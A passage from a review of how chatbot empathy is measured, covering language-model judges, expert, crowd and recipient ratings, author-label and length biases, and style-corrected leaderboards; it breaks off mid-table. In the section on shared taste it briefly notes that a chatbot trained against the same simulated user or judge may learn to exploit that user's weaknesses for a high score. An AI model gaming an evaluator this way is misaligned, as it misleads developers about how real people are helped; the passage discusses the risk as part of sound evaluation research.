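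For expressiveness, the average correlation with listeners was 0.47, but it fell to 0.25 without the easier tests, in which the text revealed the emotion or the instructions named it. Ayllon and colleagues conclude that models are good at checking a voice against a stated target and poor at unaided listening, and they use human ratings as their main evidence. That conclusion suits Hume AI, which runs its own platform for recruiting raters.

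*Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company ServiceNow, found a similar pattern. The researchers planted errors in synthetic speech, such as stress on the wrong syllable or a sentence about the death of a beloved dog read with the emotion set to "euphoric". Three linguists checked the clips on ten dimensions, which left 860 for the test. Four audio models then judged them under four kinds of prompt, from a plain question about naturalness to a separate question for each dimension. The models mostly caught errors in single words, what they caught depended on the prompt, and none was reliable across the ten dimensions. Because the planted errors were blatant, subtler ones would probably be harder for the models to catch.

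Part of the difficulty is that the linguists disagreed about expressiveness. Their agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.82 for syllable stress but only 0.46 for expressiveness, and that low agreement limits how closely any judge can match their ratings.

A language model can judge replies to emotional speech without hearing it if it is told the speaker's emotion. *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test of spoken dialogue in Chinese, includes remarks such as "You really thought of everything" in both an angry and a happy voice, and the system being tested has to work out the emotion from the sound. The judge scores the text of each reply from 0 to 5, using a label for the emotion and examples of acceptable answers. It scores each reply three times to even out random variation, and people checked the rubrics. The researchers used a separate emotion classifier to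 assess the tone of the system's own voice, partly to avoid the biases of a powerful general model.

### Judging the timing of a conversation

Language models have also judged turn-taking without hearing the audio. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, trained a voice system to choose better moments to speak, give a backchannel or fall silent. They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to compare it with a version that lacked this training, ignoring the quality of the answers. They gave Gemini the words of both sides with their start and end times, and a summary of each version's rhythm, such as the typical pause after the user finished and the total time spent talking over the user.

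Before relying on these votes, the researchers ran a sanity check on 26 phone conversations. They moved the system's speech one second later or earlier without changing the words. Gemini then had to choose between the original timing and the altered one, this time without the summary.

| Comparison | Conversations | Gemini's choices | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing-trained system against the other version, phone calls | 26 | 20 to 6 | 76.9% |
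| The same, other recorded conversations | 383 | 264 to 117, with 2 ties | 69.3% |
| Original timing against one second late | 26 | 18 to 8 | 69.2% |
| Original timing against one second early | 26 | 21 to 5 | 80.8% |

The check is a good idea, and it shows that Gemini responds to timing to some extent. But with 26 conversations, the 69.2% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A one-second shift is also large in conversation, so the test doesn't establish that Gemini can detect smaller ones.

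The main comparison has two more problems. The researchers randomised the order of the two candidates in the sanity check, but in the main comparison the new system was always candidate B. Any bias in Gemini towards the second position would inflate both win rates. The summary of pauses and overlaps also describes much the same behaviour that the training rewarded, so Gemini's judgements may have repeated the automatic measurements instead of providing separate evidence.

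Li, Wu and colleagues treat the votes as evidence of a better experience for users. To validate that, they would need to play the same pairs to listeners in random order and check whether Gemini agrees with listeners as often as they agree with each other. An easier first step would be to give Gemini the timestamps of the altered clips that Zhang and colleagues made for *TurnNat*, since people have already voted on those clips. The strongest evidence would come from people who had talked to both versions, since a pause that looks harmless on a timeline can feel cold to someone waiting for an answer.

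### Self-preference

Language models tend to rate their own writing, and that of closely related models, above other writing of similar quality. One explanation, given in the post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, is that a judge has to work out its own answer to assess another, and the two answers are more likely to match if they come from the same model. The post also reports evidence that the preference is causally linked to models' ability to recognise their own text.

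Self-preference is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may really be better. An example in EQ-Bench 3's documentation unintentionally shows this problem. Mistral Medium 3 judges itself and the older Mistral Large, giving itself 83.7 on the rubric and Mistral Large 76.8. It also puts itself 146 Elo points ahead, which predicts that it would win 70% of comparisons. The newer model may deserve its lead, but we can't tell from scores it gave itself.

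*Beyond the Surface*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, separates a judge's bias towards its own answers from real differences in quality by using an outside measure of quality, called gold judgements. If a judge scores its own answers higher than the gold judgements warrant, the excess is bias. This is straightforward for questions with right answers. For empathy, the gold judgements would have to come from people, ideally the person who received the reply. In AttuneBench, which came close to this, most models preferred their own drafts to the participants' ideal replies.

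The usual precaution against family bias is to stop models from judging systems in their own family, as HEART did. AttuneBench used Mistral Large to score drafts that included Mistral Large's own, and the benchmark's website warns of possible bias. When judges give ratings on a scale, excluding family members means that each system faces a different set of judges. A strict judge then lowers the scores of every system except those in its own family, which it doesn't rate. A mixed-effects model with a term for each judge can correct for this. Publishing each judge's bias also helps. Judgemark, EQ-Bench's test of models as judges of creative writing, has separate columns for a judge's bias towards itself and towards its family (EQ-Bench, *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*).

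### Shared taste, and why panels help less than they seem to

The most common way to reduce one judge's biases is to average the scores of several. If one judge favours long replies and another favours short ones, their average will favour neither. But models trained on similar text and similar human feedback often share biases, and averaging can't remove those. For example, three judges may all prefer a generic message of sympathy as the reply to the woman whose father has cancer.

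Tiwari's figures give an idea of the size of the problem. The two judges had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, higher than either had with people. If every judge on a panel has the same correlation r with people, and c with each other judge, the correlation between the panel's average and people is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × c))

where k is the number of judges. With r at 0.31 (the average for these two judges) and c at 0.53, two judges reach 0.35, three reach 0.37, and a hundred reach only 0.42. If the judges' scores were unrelated to each other, three would reach 0.53. A panel should therefore consist of models that disagree with each other for good reasons, and adding one that merely echoes the rest gains almost nothing. Using models from different companies may help, but researchers should measure the correlation instead of assuming that it is low.

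Shared taste is most worrying when one model is used in several roles. *MICA* (2026) describes EMPA, a benchmark in which a chatbot has up to 45 turns to calm a distressed user and meet their emotional needs. Gemini 2.5 Pro both plays the user and judges the result, so a chatbot could score well with replies that work on Gemini, whether or not they would soothe a person. *EIBench* uses the same simulated user for training and testing, so a model may learn to exploit that user's particular weaknesses and earn a high score for it. Keeping the simulator, the judge and the training signal separate makes this less likely.

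### Checking a judge against people

Planting flaws in conversations is an easy way to screen out bad judges. *RankJudge* generates pairs of conversations about documents in machine learning, biomedicine and finance, and puts a single flaw in one conversation of each pair, such as the assistant contradicting itself or forgetting an instruction. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw, so guessing rarely earns credit. The 21 judges' ratings spanned nearly 1,200 Elo points, and the weaker judges tended to name the same type of flaw for everything. Rewriting the prompt for one middling judge didn't make it competitive.

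Researchers could test whether a judge detects a lack of empathy by adding one dismissive sentence to a kind reply. A judge that misses the sentence is no use for finding cold chatbots. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a judge that passes may still rank two decent replies differently than people would.

To check a language model's ratings, researchers need human ratings of the same kind of conversation on the same question. They should report how well the model agrees with people on each question separately, since some questions are much harder to judge than others. They should also repeat the comparison when the chatbots or the language change, as Kargi and Salinas had to.

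Who rates the dialogues matters as much as how many people do. If the raters are outside readers, even the best possible judge will learn to predict outside readers' ratings, including their wrong guesses about what the woman wanted. A developer who wants to know how she felt has to calibrate the judge on ratings from people in her position.

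## Whether experts, crowd workers and the people being supported agree

Experts, crowd workers and the people in distress often give different scores, so it matters whose ratings developers use to check a language-model judge.

### The same 200 conversations, judged three ways

Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, one for each instrument they tested: Empathetic Dialogues, EPITOME, Perceived Empathy and Lend an Ear. The problems people discussed ranged from awkward social incidents to self-harm, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026). In all 200 conversations, the supporter was a person, not a chatbot.

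Three experts answered all 21 of the instruments' questions. The researchers also averaged the ratings of one to 11 crowd workers per conversation. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as well, which gave similar ratings, and used Gemini's for the main comparison.

The median weighted kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median rating. For the crowd and the experts, the preprint gives 0.33 in its results and 0.20 in its discussion. The 21 values in its table have a median of 0.33, so the 0.20 is probably a mistake. The medians hide large differences between questions:

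| Question | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explores the person's feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encourages the person to elaborate | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gives unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
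| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrases to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicates understanding | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agree most about questions and advice, which they can point to in the text. They agree much less about whether a reply communicates understanding, with a median agreement of 0.29 across three pairs of experts. Two of the experts agreed with each other at 0.62, but the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The third expert apparently read the question differently, which a clearer definition might fix.

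Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is". The data mostly support him, since Gemini tended to do well on the questions that experts found easy (a correlation of 0.67). Dismissal was an exception. In a further test of all three models with two styles of prompt, none reached a kappa above 0.14 with the experts on that question. Clearly dismissive replies may have been rare, which lowers kappa, but the experts reached 0.49 with each other on the same conversations. Hospitals should not rely on these judges to screen out dismissive chatbots.

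A rough estimate puts Gemini's agreement with the three experts somewhat below what a fourth expert would reach, even though its kappa of 0.60 is slightly higher than the 0.58 between experts. Gemini was compared with the median of the three experts, which is steadier than any one expert and so easier to agree with. If the experts agree with each other at 0.58, the formula for panels of judges suggests that a fourth, equally good expert would agree with their average at about 0.68. This estimate is rough because it treats kappa as a correlation.

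Gemini also had more help than the crowd workers. Its prompt included three conversations that the experts had scored and a guide to empathic listening with examples of good and bad replies. One bad example is asking a lonely person whether they can talk to anyone else. In one EPITOME conversation, the supporter asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts marked this as a weak attempt to explore the person's feelings because it pushed the work of support onto others. A crowd worker, who had not seen the guide, gave it the top score. The results are good evidence that a model can apply a standard it has been given, but much weaker evidence that it understands empathy better than the public does.

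### Why F1 scores mislead here

Many papers treat the experts' median rating as correct and use F1 to score how well a judge's labels match it. Kumar and colleagues argue that this works badly for empathy ratings.

F1 gives no credit for near misses. Suppose experts rate six replies 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The judge never matches the experts, so its F1 is 0, but its weighted kappa is 0.85. When one answer is very common, F1 can be high while kappa is low. The two raters who each called 90 of 100 chatbot replies empathic had a kappa of 0.11, but rater B's F1 for the "empathic" label would be 0.91 if rater A's answers counted as correct.

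F1 also depends on the number of scale points, because exact matches are easier with fewer options. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME, which has three points, and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy, which has seven. But their average weighted kappa was lower on EPITOME (0.46) than on Perceived Empathy (0.60).

Some researchers avoid this by splitting the scale into "high" and "low", but the result then depends on where they split it. On whether a reply would make the person feel accepted, the crowd's F1 against one of the experts ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the cut-off.

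### Experts trained in different ways

All three experts in this study were among its authors, and one had trained with another. Experts with less in common may agree much less. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) chose three psychiatrists with different specialities and approaches to treatment. After practising with the scales for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health.

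For empathy and validation, the intraclass correlation was 0.20 for a single psychiatrist and only 0.44 for the average of all three. Active listening, the most reliable of the eight scales, reached 0.30 for a single psychiatrist. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on psychosis, suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply would do the most damage.

Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement came from differences in strictness. The most generous psychiatrist's average empathy score was 1.24 points higher than the strictest's on a five-point scale, a gap that a mixed-effects model could correct. But the psychiatrists also seemed to interpret the same terms differently. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and for the chatbot's openness about its limits were closely correlated (0.90), while another's were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

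The psychiatrists explained their approaches in interviews. The first began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient if it couldn't. The second worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat. The third wanted replies to suit the person's culture and gave high marks for openness only when the chatbot stated that it was an AI and not a professional. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that none of the psychiatrists would defend. That seems right for questions of policy, such as whether a chatbot must always state its limits. But the study had only one psychiatrist for each approach, so it can't show how common the approaches are.

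Similarity between the replies may also have lowered agreement. An intraclass correlation tends to fall when replies are alike, because raters' habits then account for more of the variation in scores. Four polished chatbots probably differ less than the volunteers and crowd workers rated by Kumar and colleagues' experts, so the 0.20 for chatbots is not strictly comparable with the 0.58 for people.

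Still, experts can agree when they rate chatbot replies. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two annotators from one university's counselling programme rate 60 replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to Reddit posts. They scored how far each reply comforted the person ("soothe"), offered another way of seeing the situation ("reframe"), or agreed with the person's account of events and who was to blame ("endorse"). If the woman whose father has cancer complains that her brother never visits, "it makes sense that you're angry" soothes her, while "he obviously doesn't care" endorses her account.

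The two annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. They came from the same programme, used detailed definitions that a clinical psychologist had helped to write, and rated replies chosen to include both high and low levels of endorsement, all of which raise agreement.

Clinicians also disagreed in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Fifteen licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations. Two clinicians gave the same rating 36% of the time on whether the chatbot took appropriate action and 48% of the time on whether it detected the risk, the lowest and highest rates of agreement. These percentages are not corrected for chance. The clinicians rated the chatbot's behaviour as actively damaging 7% of the time, a rating that the language-model judge never gave.

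A report that "experts" rated a chatbot is of little use unless it also describes their training and how well they agreed. High agreement between people from one programme shows that the programme teaches a consistent standard, but not that the standard is right for someone in distress.

### What crowd workers miss

Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on most questions and were more likely to respond favorably to conversations that the experts criticized. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The comparison is a little unfair to the crowd workers, because up to 11 of them rated each conversation and any one could produce the mismatch. In EPITOME, where a single trained worker rated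 each reply, the workers found a strong expression of understanding in 50% of conversations and the experts in 20%.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers give credit for good intentions. The workers may also have made less effort than the experts, or had less practice in telling a supportive phrase from an effective one.

Chi and colleagues found a similar pattern when 94 American adults rated GPT-5.6's replies. About three people rated each reply, and the majority noticed 86% of the comforting behaviours that both counselling annotators had marked, but also reported comfort in 41% of the cases where both annotators had found none. They were more likely to miss endorsement, noticing only 18 of 30 instances (60%) and reporting it in 14% of the cases where both annotators had marked it absent. The model wrote some replies as a friend and some as a therapist. Friend-style replies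 contained more endorsement across the full set of nearly 9,000, but the raters found the two styles about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4).

The evidence on endorsement is weaker than it looks. The margin around the 60% figure runs from 42% to 75%, and the two annotators did not agree well with each other on endorsement. Agreement between the lay raters' average and the annotators' average was 0.41, about the same as the 0.40 between the two annotators. Averages are steadier than single ratings, so this comparison favors the lay raters, but it still makes it hard to defend a simple division between experts who see endorsement and a public that doesn't. Despite the paper's title, none of the raters were users; they were reading replies to strangers' posts.

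Ordinary people do much better when asked which of two replies is more empathetic. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, participants reliably judged replies that met the researchers' criteria to express more empathy, although people often failed to express it in their own. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports that users gave very different scores to the same text but generally rated an empathetic reply above a colder one of similar length and content.

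Individual crowd scores are very noisy, however. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had 641 people each rate five pieces of relationship advice out of a pool of 100, half by people and half by GPT-4. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the rater and how much from the text:

| What people rated | Share due to the rater | Share due to the text |
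|---|---|---|
| The author detects the person's emotions | 27% | 22% |
| The author seems to share them | 32% | 19% |
| The author is motivated to engage with empathy | 29% | 21% |

The remaining half or so came from neither. The text's share is probably an underestimate, because the model counted the average difference between human and GPT-4 texts separately. But if it is about 20%, an evaluator would need around 16 different raters per text for their average to have a reliability of 0.8. Most of the crowd scores in the study by Kumar and colleagues came from far fewer, so some of the crowd's disagreement with the experts is noise that more raters would remove, though the upward bias would remain.

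### What the recipients felt

The Perceived Empathy conversations came from *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), an experiment in which the people who had described their troubles also rated the replies. On the six questions these people answered, they agreed more with crowd workers (0.33) than with experts (0.11), while agreement between crowd workers and experts was only 0.14 to 0.20.

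One explanation is that the experts miss what recipients feel. They judge a message against a theory that a good supporter asks questions, reflects feelings and holds back advice. Someone who has just told a stranger about a painful situation may be touched that the stranger wrote back at all, and an ordinary reader can imagine that more easily than an expert can. Psychotherapy research gives this explanation some support, because clients' ratings of empathy predict the results of therapy at least as well as observers' ratings do.

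The other explanation, which Kumar and colleagues raise, is that recipients and crowd workers both inflate their scores out of politeness. This could produce the whole gap, because weighted kappa falls when two raters have different averages, even if they put the replies in much the same order. It can be written as

weighted kappa = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and d is the difference between their averages. Suppose the recipients average 6 out of 7, the crowd 5.5 and the experts 4, and all three have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the crowd and the experts are equally good at working out which replies the recipients liked, each with a correlation of 0.4. The crowd's kappa with the recipients is then 0.8 / 2.25 = 0.36, and the experts' is 0.8 / 6 = 0.13. These invented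 averages almost reproduce the published figures, although in the example the experts understand the recipients exactly as well as the crowd does.

Chance could also explain much of the gap. The experts rated only 50 of these conversations, and a correlation based on 50 pairs of ratings has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 either way. The six questions overlap so heavily that they add little independent evidence.

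The easiest next step would be to recalculate agreement using correlations, which ignore differences in average ratings. If the crowd's advantage disappeared, generous scoring would be the likely cause. If it survived, a new study would be worth the expense. Researchers could ask people to describe a current trouble, collect several replies to each, and have experts and crowd workers rate them all. Each person who described a trouble would then choose between a reply the experts preferred and one the crowd preferred, knowing that the writers would never see the choice. Politeness can't raise both replies at once in a forced choice, so if recipients sided with the crowd clearly more than half the time, the experts would be missing something.

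A study with about 200 recipients would have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 split. It should also ask some of them again later, as AttuneBench's pilot did with one participant, because judges can't be expected to predict recipients' answers better than the recipients' own earlier answers do.

### Culture, gender and mental health

Kumar and colleagues treat the crowd as a single group, but groups of raters can differ. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), 1,100 people in ten countries rated how humanlike a chatbot seemed. Ratings averaged 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers grouped the countries by these same scores, which guarantees some gap, but this one is large, at more than half a standard deviation. Men and women did not differ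 significantly. The ratings measured humanlikeness, which is closer to naturalness than to empathy.

*AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025) reports that Latin American participants who discussed issues with a chatbot tagged it as disrespectful more often than Americans did, whichever version they used. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), so it needs repeating. If it holds, a chatbot that American raters consider polite may offend some of its users, and adding more American raters would not reveal the problem.

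Evidence about gender is even weaker. In the study of social media posts, readers who resembled the writer were only slightly better at naming the writer's emotions, and the comparison can't separate the effect of gender from those of age and race. This evidence doesn't justify adjusting empathy scores for the raters' gender.

Mental health may matter more, although the evidence comes from therapy, not chatbots. In their 2011 review, Elliott and colleagues cite older findings that patients who are very sensitive, suspicious or hostile to authority do relatively poorly with especially empathic and accepting therapists. They also note that some fragile clients may find the usual expressions of empathy intrusive. A reply that names someone's pain and asks to hear more would score highly with most crowd workers but could drive such people away.

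Ordinary raters can't stand in for the people being supported just by imagining themselves in their place. *EMPA* (2026) tested this in a pilot with personas including elite climbers, people with rare diseases and people who hated themselves. The annotators disagreed substantially, and their ratings drifted towards stereotypes. The benchmark's developers concluded that they would need raters who actually resembled each persona, which is rarely realistic on a large scale, and stopped treating the role-played ratings as ground truth.

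A chatbot for a narrower group of users is easier to test properly, because its developer can recruit raters from the people it serves. The developer should then report each group's scores separately. If 80% of raters give a reply 4.5 and the other 20% give it 2.5, the average is a respectable 4.1, and readers who see only that average can't tell that the reply failed a fifth of the raters.

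## What raters respond to besides empathy

Raters can agree with one another while reacting to something other than empathy, such as the length of a reply or who they think wrote it. Most of the evidence comes from studies that compare chatbots' replies with people's, because the two usually differ in several ways at once.

### Length and polish

Many of these studies build on an experiment by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. The researchers took 195 medical questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, each with an answer from a physician whose credentials the moderators had checked. They pasted each question into ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and removed phrases from the answers that revealed the author. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers. They preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6%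 of the 585 evaluations and rated its empathy 3.65 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.15 for the physicians.

ChatGPT's answers were also about four times as long as the physicians', averaging 211 words against 52. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer to someone who had splashed bleach in their eye. The physician said it "sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave a number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry, explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, listed the symptoms that would need a doctor, and said that blindness was unlikely.

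Ayers and colleagues checked the effect of length by keeping only the physicians' longer answers. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4% for answers above the median length and to 62.0% for the longest quarter. In Elo terms, ChatGPT's lead shrank from 226 points to 85. The researchers correctly concluded that ChatGPT did better even against the longest physician answers, but those answers were still short. Three-quarters of the physicians' answers had 62 words or fewer, and the published average and quartiles imply that the longest quarter averaged at most about 173 words. The check therefore never compared answers of equal length. Physicians who wrote more may also have taken more care, so length may not explain the whole drop.

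The five evaluators were also authors of the paper, and they acknowledge that they could have mistaken length for empathy.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, looked for other differences between the physicians' and ChatGPT's answers. Eleven research assistants coded 65 of the same pairs on a three-point scale, without knowing that AI had written any of the answers. ChatGPT's answers contained more validation and reassurance, which are part of empathic communication, but the largest difference was that the physicians' answers seemed more hurried (2.42 against 1.11). ChatGPT's answers were also more clearly structured (2.04 against 1.29) and contained more medical information (2.07 against 1.51). Among the physicians' answers, those that gave structured guidance and encouraged follow-up got higher empathy ratings. This is only a correlation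 across 65 answers, but it suggests that raters give somewhat higher empathy ratings to answers just for being complete and well organized.

A cleaner test is to match the length of the replies before anyone rates them. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation and later rate a reply to it, and had Bing Chat match the median length of the human replies. A reanalysis of the published data from 455 people, on a Korean statistics course page called *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, implies that the AI replies made recipients feel more heard by about 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale, or a little under half a standard deviation. Length therefore doesn't explain all of AI's advantage. But the human writers were other participants in the study, with no particular skill at comforting people.

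### The people a chatbot is up against

A chatbot's lead over people depends heavily on who wrote the human replies. Ruben and colleagues warn that volunteers' replies to strangers on Reddit probably don't represent how doctors write to their own patients.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with five volunteers from crisis helplines in Toronto. GPT-4 and the volunteers replied to the same ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. In one of the paper's four experiments, 126 people compared the replies without knowing who had written them. They rated GPT-4's replies 0.83 of a point more compassionate on a five-point scale and chose them 74% of the time.

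Helpline volunteers train for phone calls, where they can use their voice and ask questions. In a supplementary comparison, raters judged their written replies no more compassionate than those of crowd workers selected for writing well. Either the training adds little to written replies, or it adds something that readers of a single message don't notice.

Choosing better human replies can remove most of the gap between AI and human empathy ratings. In Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants imagined themselves in situations such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, chose to hear from a person or an AI, and rated the reply. The AI's replies scored 0.83 points higher for empathy on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, but 0.18 points higher when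 the human replies came from the helpline volunteers and selected crowd workers. The situations also changed, and half were now happy, so the better human writing may not account for all of the drop.

Results from medicine are mixed. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found eight studies that measured empathy. In most of them, raters scored AI replies as highly as physicians' or higher, and one found no significant difference. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients gave AI and physician replies the same median empathy score, 4 out of 5, on messages about patient education, but the physicians' scores were slightly better overall.

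*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* covers explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Thirty health professionals gave 4 or more out of 5 for empathy to an estimated 43.0% of explanations by physicians alone, 42.1% of those by AI alone, and 85.2% of AI drafts revised by physicians. The claim that AI is more empathetic than doctors is therefore well supported for brief answers on a public forum but much weaker elsewhere.

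### Who the rater thinks wrote it

People rate the same words lower when they believe a machine wrote them. In the experiment on feeling heard, Yin and colleagues varied the label separately from the true author, so some people read AI replies labeled as human and others read human replies labeled as AI. According to *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, the label and the true author had independent effects. An AI label lowered the feeling of being heard by about 0.7 points, while the AI's wording raised it by 0.6. When the labels were accurate, AI and human replies scored about the same.

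Ruben and colleagues used the same design with the Reddit answers and 1,454 American adults. Each participant read one question, imagined being the patient, and rated one answer. The average empathy ratings, out of 5, were:

| | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's answer | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The text of an answer affected its rating about three times as much as the author label did here, probably because the physicians' answers were so short. ChatGPT's answers labeled as a physician's scored highest.

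The size of the label effect is uncertain because of how Ruben and colleagues excluded participants. They recruited 2,484 people and dropped those who failed attention checks, including anyone who misremembered the answer's stated author. In the final sample, 978 people had read an answer labelled as a physician's and only 476 had read one labelled as a chatbot's. If the checks removed more people from one group than the other, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

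Larger studies had similar results. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) covers nine studies with 6,282 people, in which AI wrote all the replies. According to Wenger and colleagues' summary, people rated replies as more empathetic when the label named a human author, and less empathetic the more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

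In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated advice labelled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". They rated the "human" advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathetic than the "AI" advice, and the "human + AI" advice as low as the "AI" advice. They rated all three equally easy to understand, so the label didn't lower all their ratings. A hospital that tells patients a doctor has edited an AI draft may therefore get empathy ratings as low as if it had labelled the advice "AI".

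Raters who know which replies an AI wrote may still prefer them. When Ovsyannikova and colleagues told raters who had written each reply, GPT-4's lead over the helpline volunteers fell from 0.83 to 0.38, and raters chose its replies 62% of the time instead of 74%. But people may rate an AI's replies higher and still not choose to receive them. Wenger and colleagues truthfully told participants the source of each reply, and in three studies people chose the human 57.1%, 57.8% and 62.1% of the time. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so the AI's high ratings come from times when people were open to hearing from it.

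Whether the label effect counts as a bias depends on the purpose of the test. Raters shouldn't know the author when researchers want to find out which wording is more empathetic. But a company testing how its chatbot will make people feel should tell raters that the words come from a machine, because its users will know that too. Much of the enthusiasm for empathetic AI comes from blind tests, which don't show how people respond when a company is honest that its chatbot is a machine.

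### Order and display

When raters see two replies together, some will favour the one on the left or the one they read first. As with model judges, varying the order cancels most of this advantage, and Ayers and colleagues randomised the order of their replies. The measured gap between two systems is still very slightly too small. For example, if people would prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y 60% of the time if position had no effect, and the first position is worth 100 Elo points, X wins 59% of votes in random order.

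Randomising doesn't remove the effect of showing two replies together. A curt answer may look worse beside a thorough one than it would alone. Health professionals who saw both Reddit answers rated them 1.5 points apart on empathy, while participants in the later study by Ruben and colleagues, who each saw only one answer, gave ratings that differed by about one point. The second group were members of the public, so the display may explain only part of the difference between the studies, or none of it. Still, patients normally receive one answer, which is a good reason to show raters one.

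Votes collected inside a working chat application can also favor the model the user has already been talking to. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, occasionally interrupts users of its chat application to ask which of two replies they prefer, one from the current model and one from a rival model that joins the conversation midway. The company estimates the advantage of already being in the conversation and removes it from the ratings.

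### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Nobody can randomise the length of a reply in the same way, because a system's replies come with their length. Leaderboards can instead correct for it afterwards. The basic Bradley–Terry model explains each vote only by the strengths of the two systems. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an extended version, which in Elo points amounts to

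probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D / 400))

D = (R_A − R_B) + a × (extra length of A's reply) + b × (extra formatting in A's reply) + c

R_A and R_B are the ratings, as before. a and b are the Elo points that each extra unit of length and formatting adds, respectively, and c is any advantage from position on the screen. If a and b are zero, the model is the basic one plus a term for position. Maximum likelihood, which also fits the basic model, estimates the ratings and a, b and c together. Scale AI measures length in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and formatting by counting elements such as headings and lists. It also adds a term for how long each reply took to load.

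As an example involving only length, suppose people compare chatbots X and Y 200 times. The replies are equally long in half of the comparisons, and X's reply is 100 words longer in the other half.

| | Votes | X wins | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 100 | 54 | 28 |
| X's reply 100 words longer | 100 | 70 | 147 |
| All votes together | 200 | 124 | 85 |

The ordinary model uses only the last row and puts X 85 points ahead. The extended model fits the first two rows separately. When the lengths are equal, the length term is zero, so the difference in ratings must be 28. The length term for 100 extra words is therefore 147 − 28 = 119 points. Correcting for length reduces X's lead from 85 points to 28.

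The correction also makes X's lead less certain. The 95% interval runs from about 37 to 137 points before the correction and from about −40 to 98 after it, because only the 100 comparisons of equal length now directly inform the ratings. A leaderboard with dozens of systems loses less certainty, since it can estimate the effect of length from every pair.

In the votes that Scale AI collected, a reply that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Correcting for style rearranged the September 2025 ranking:

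| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Length, formatting and loading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
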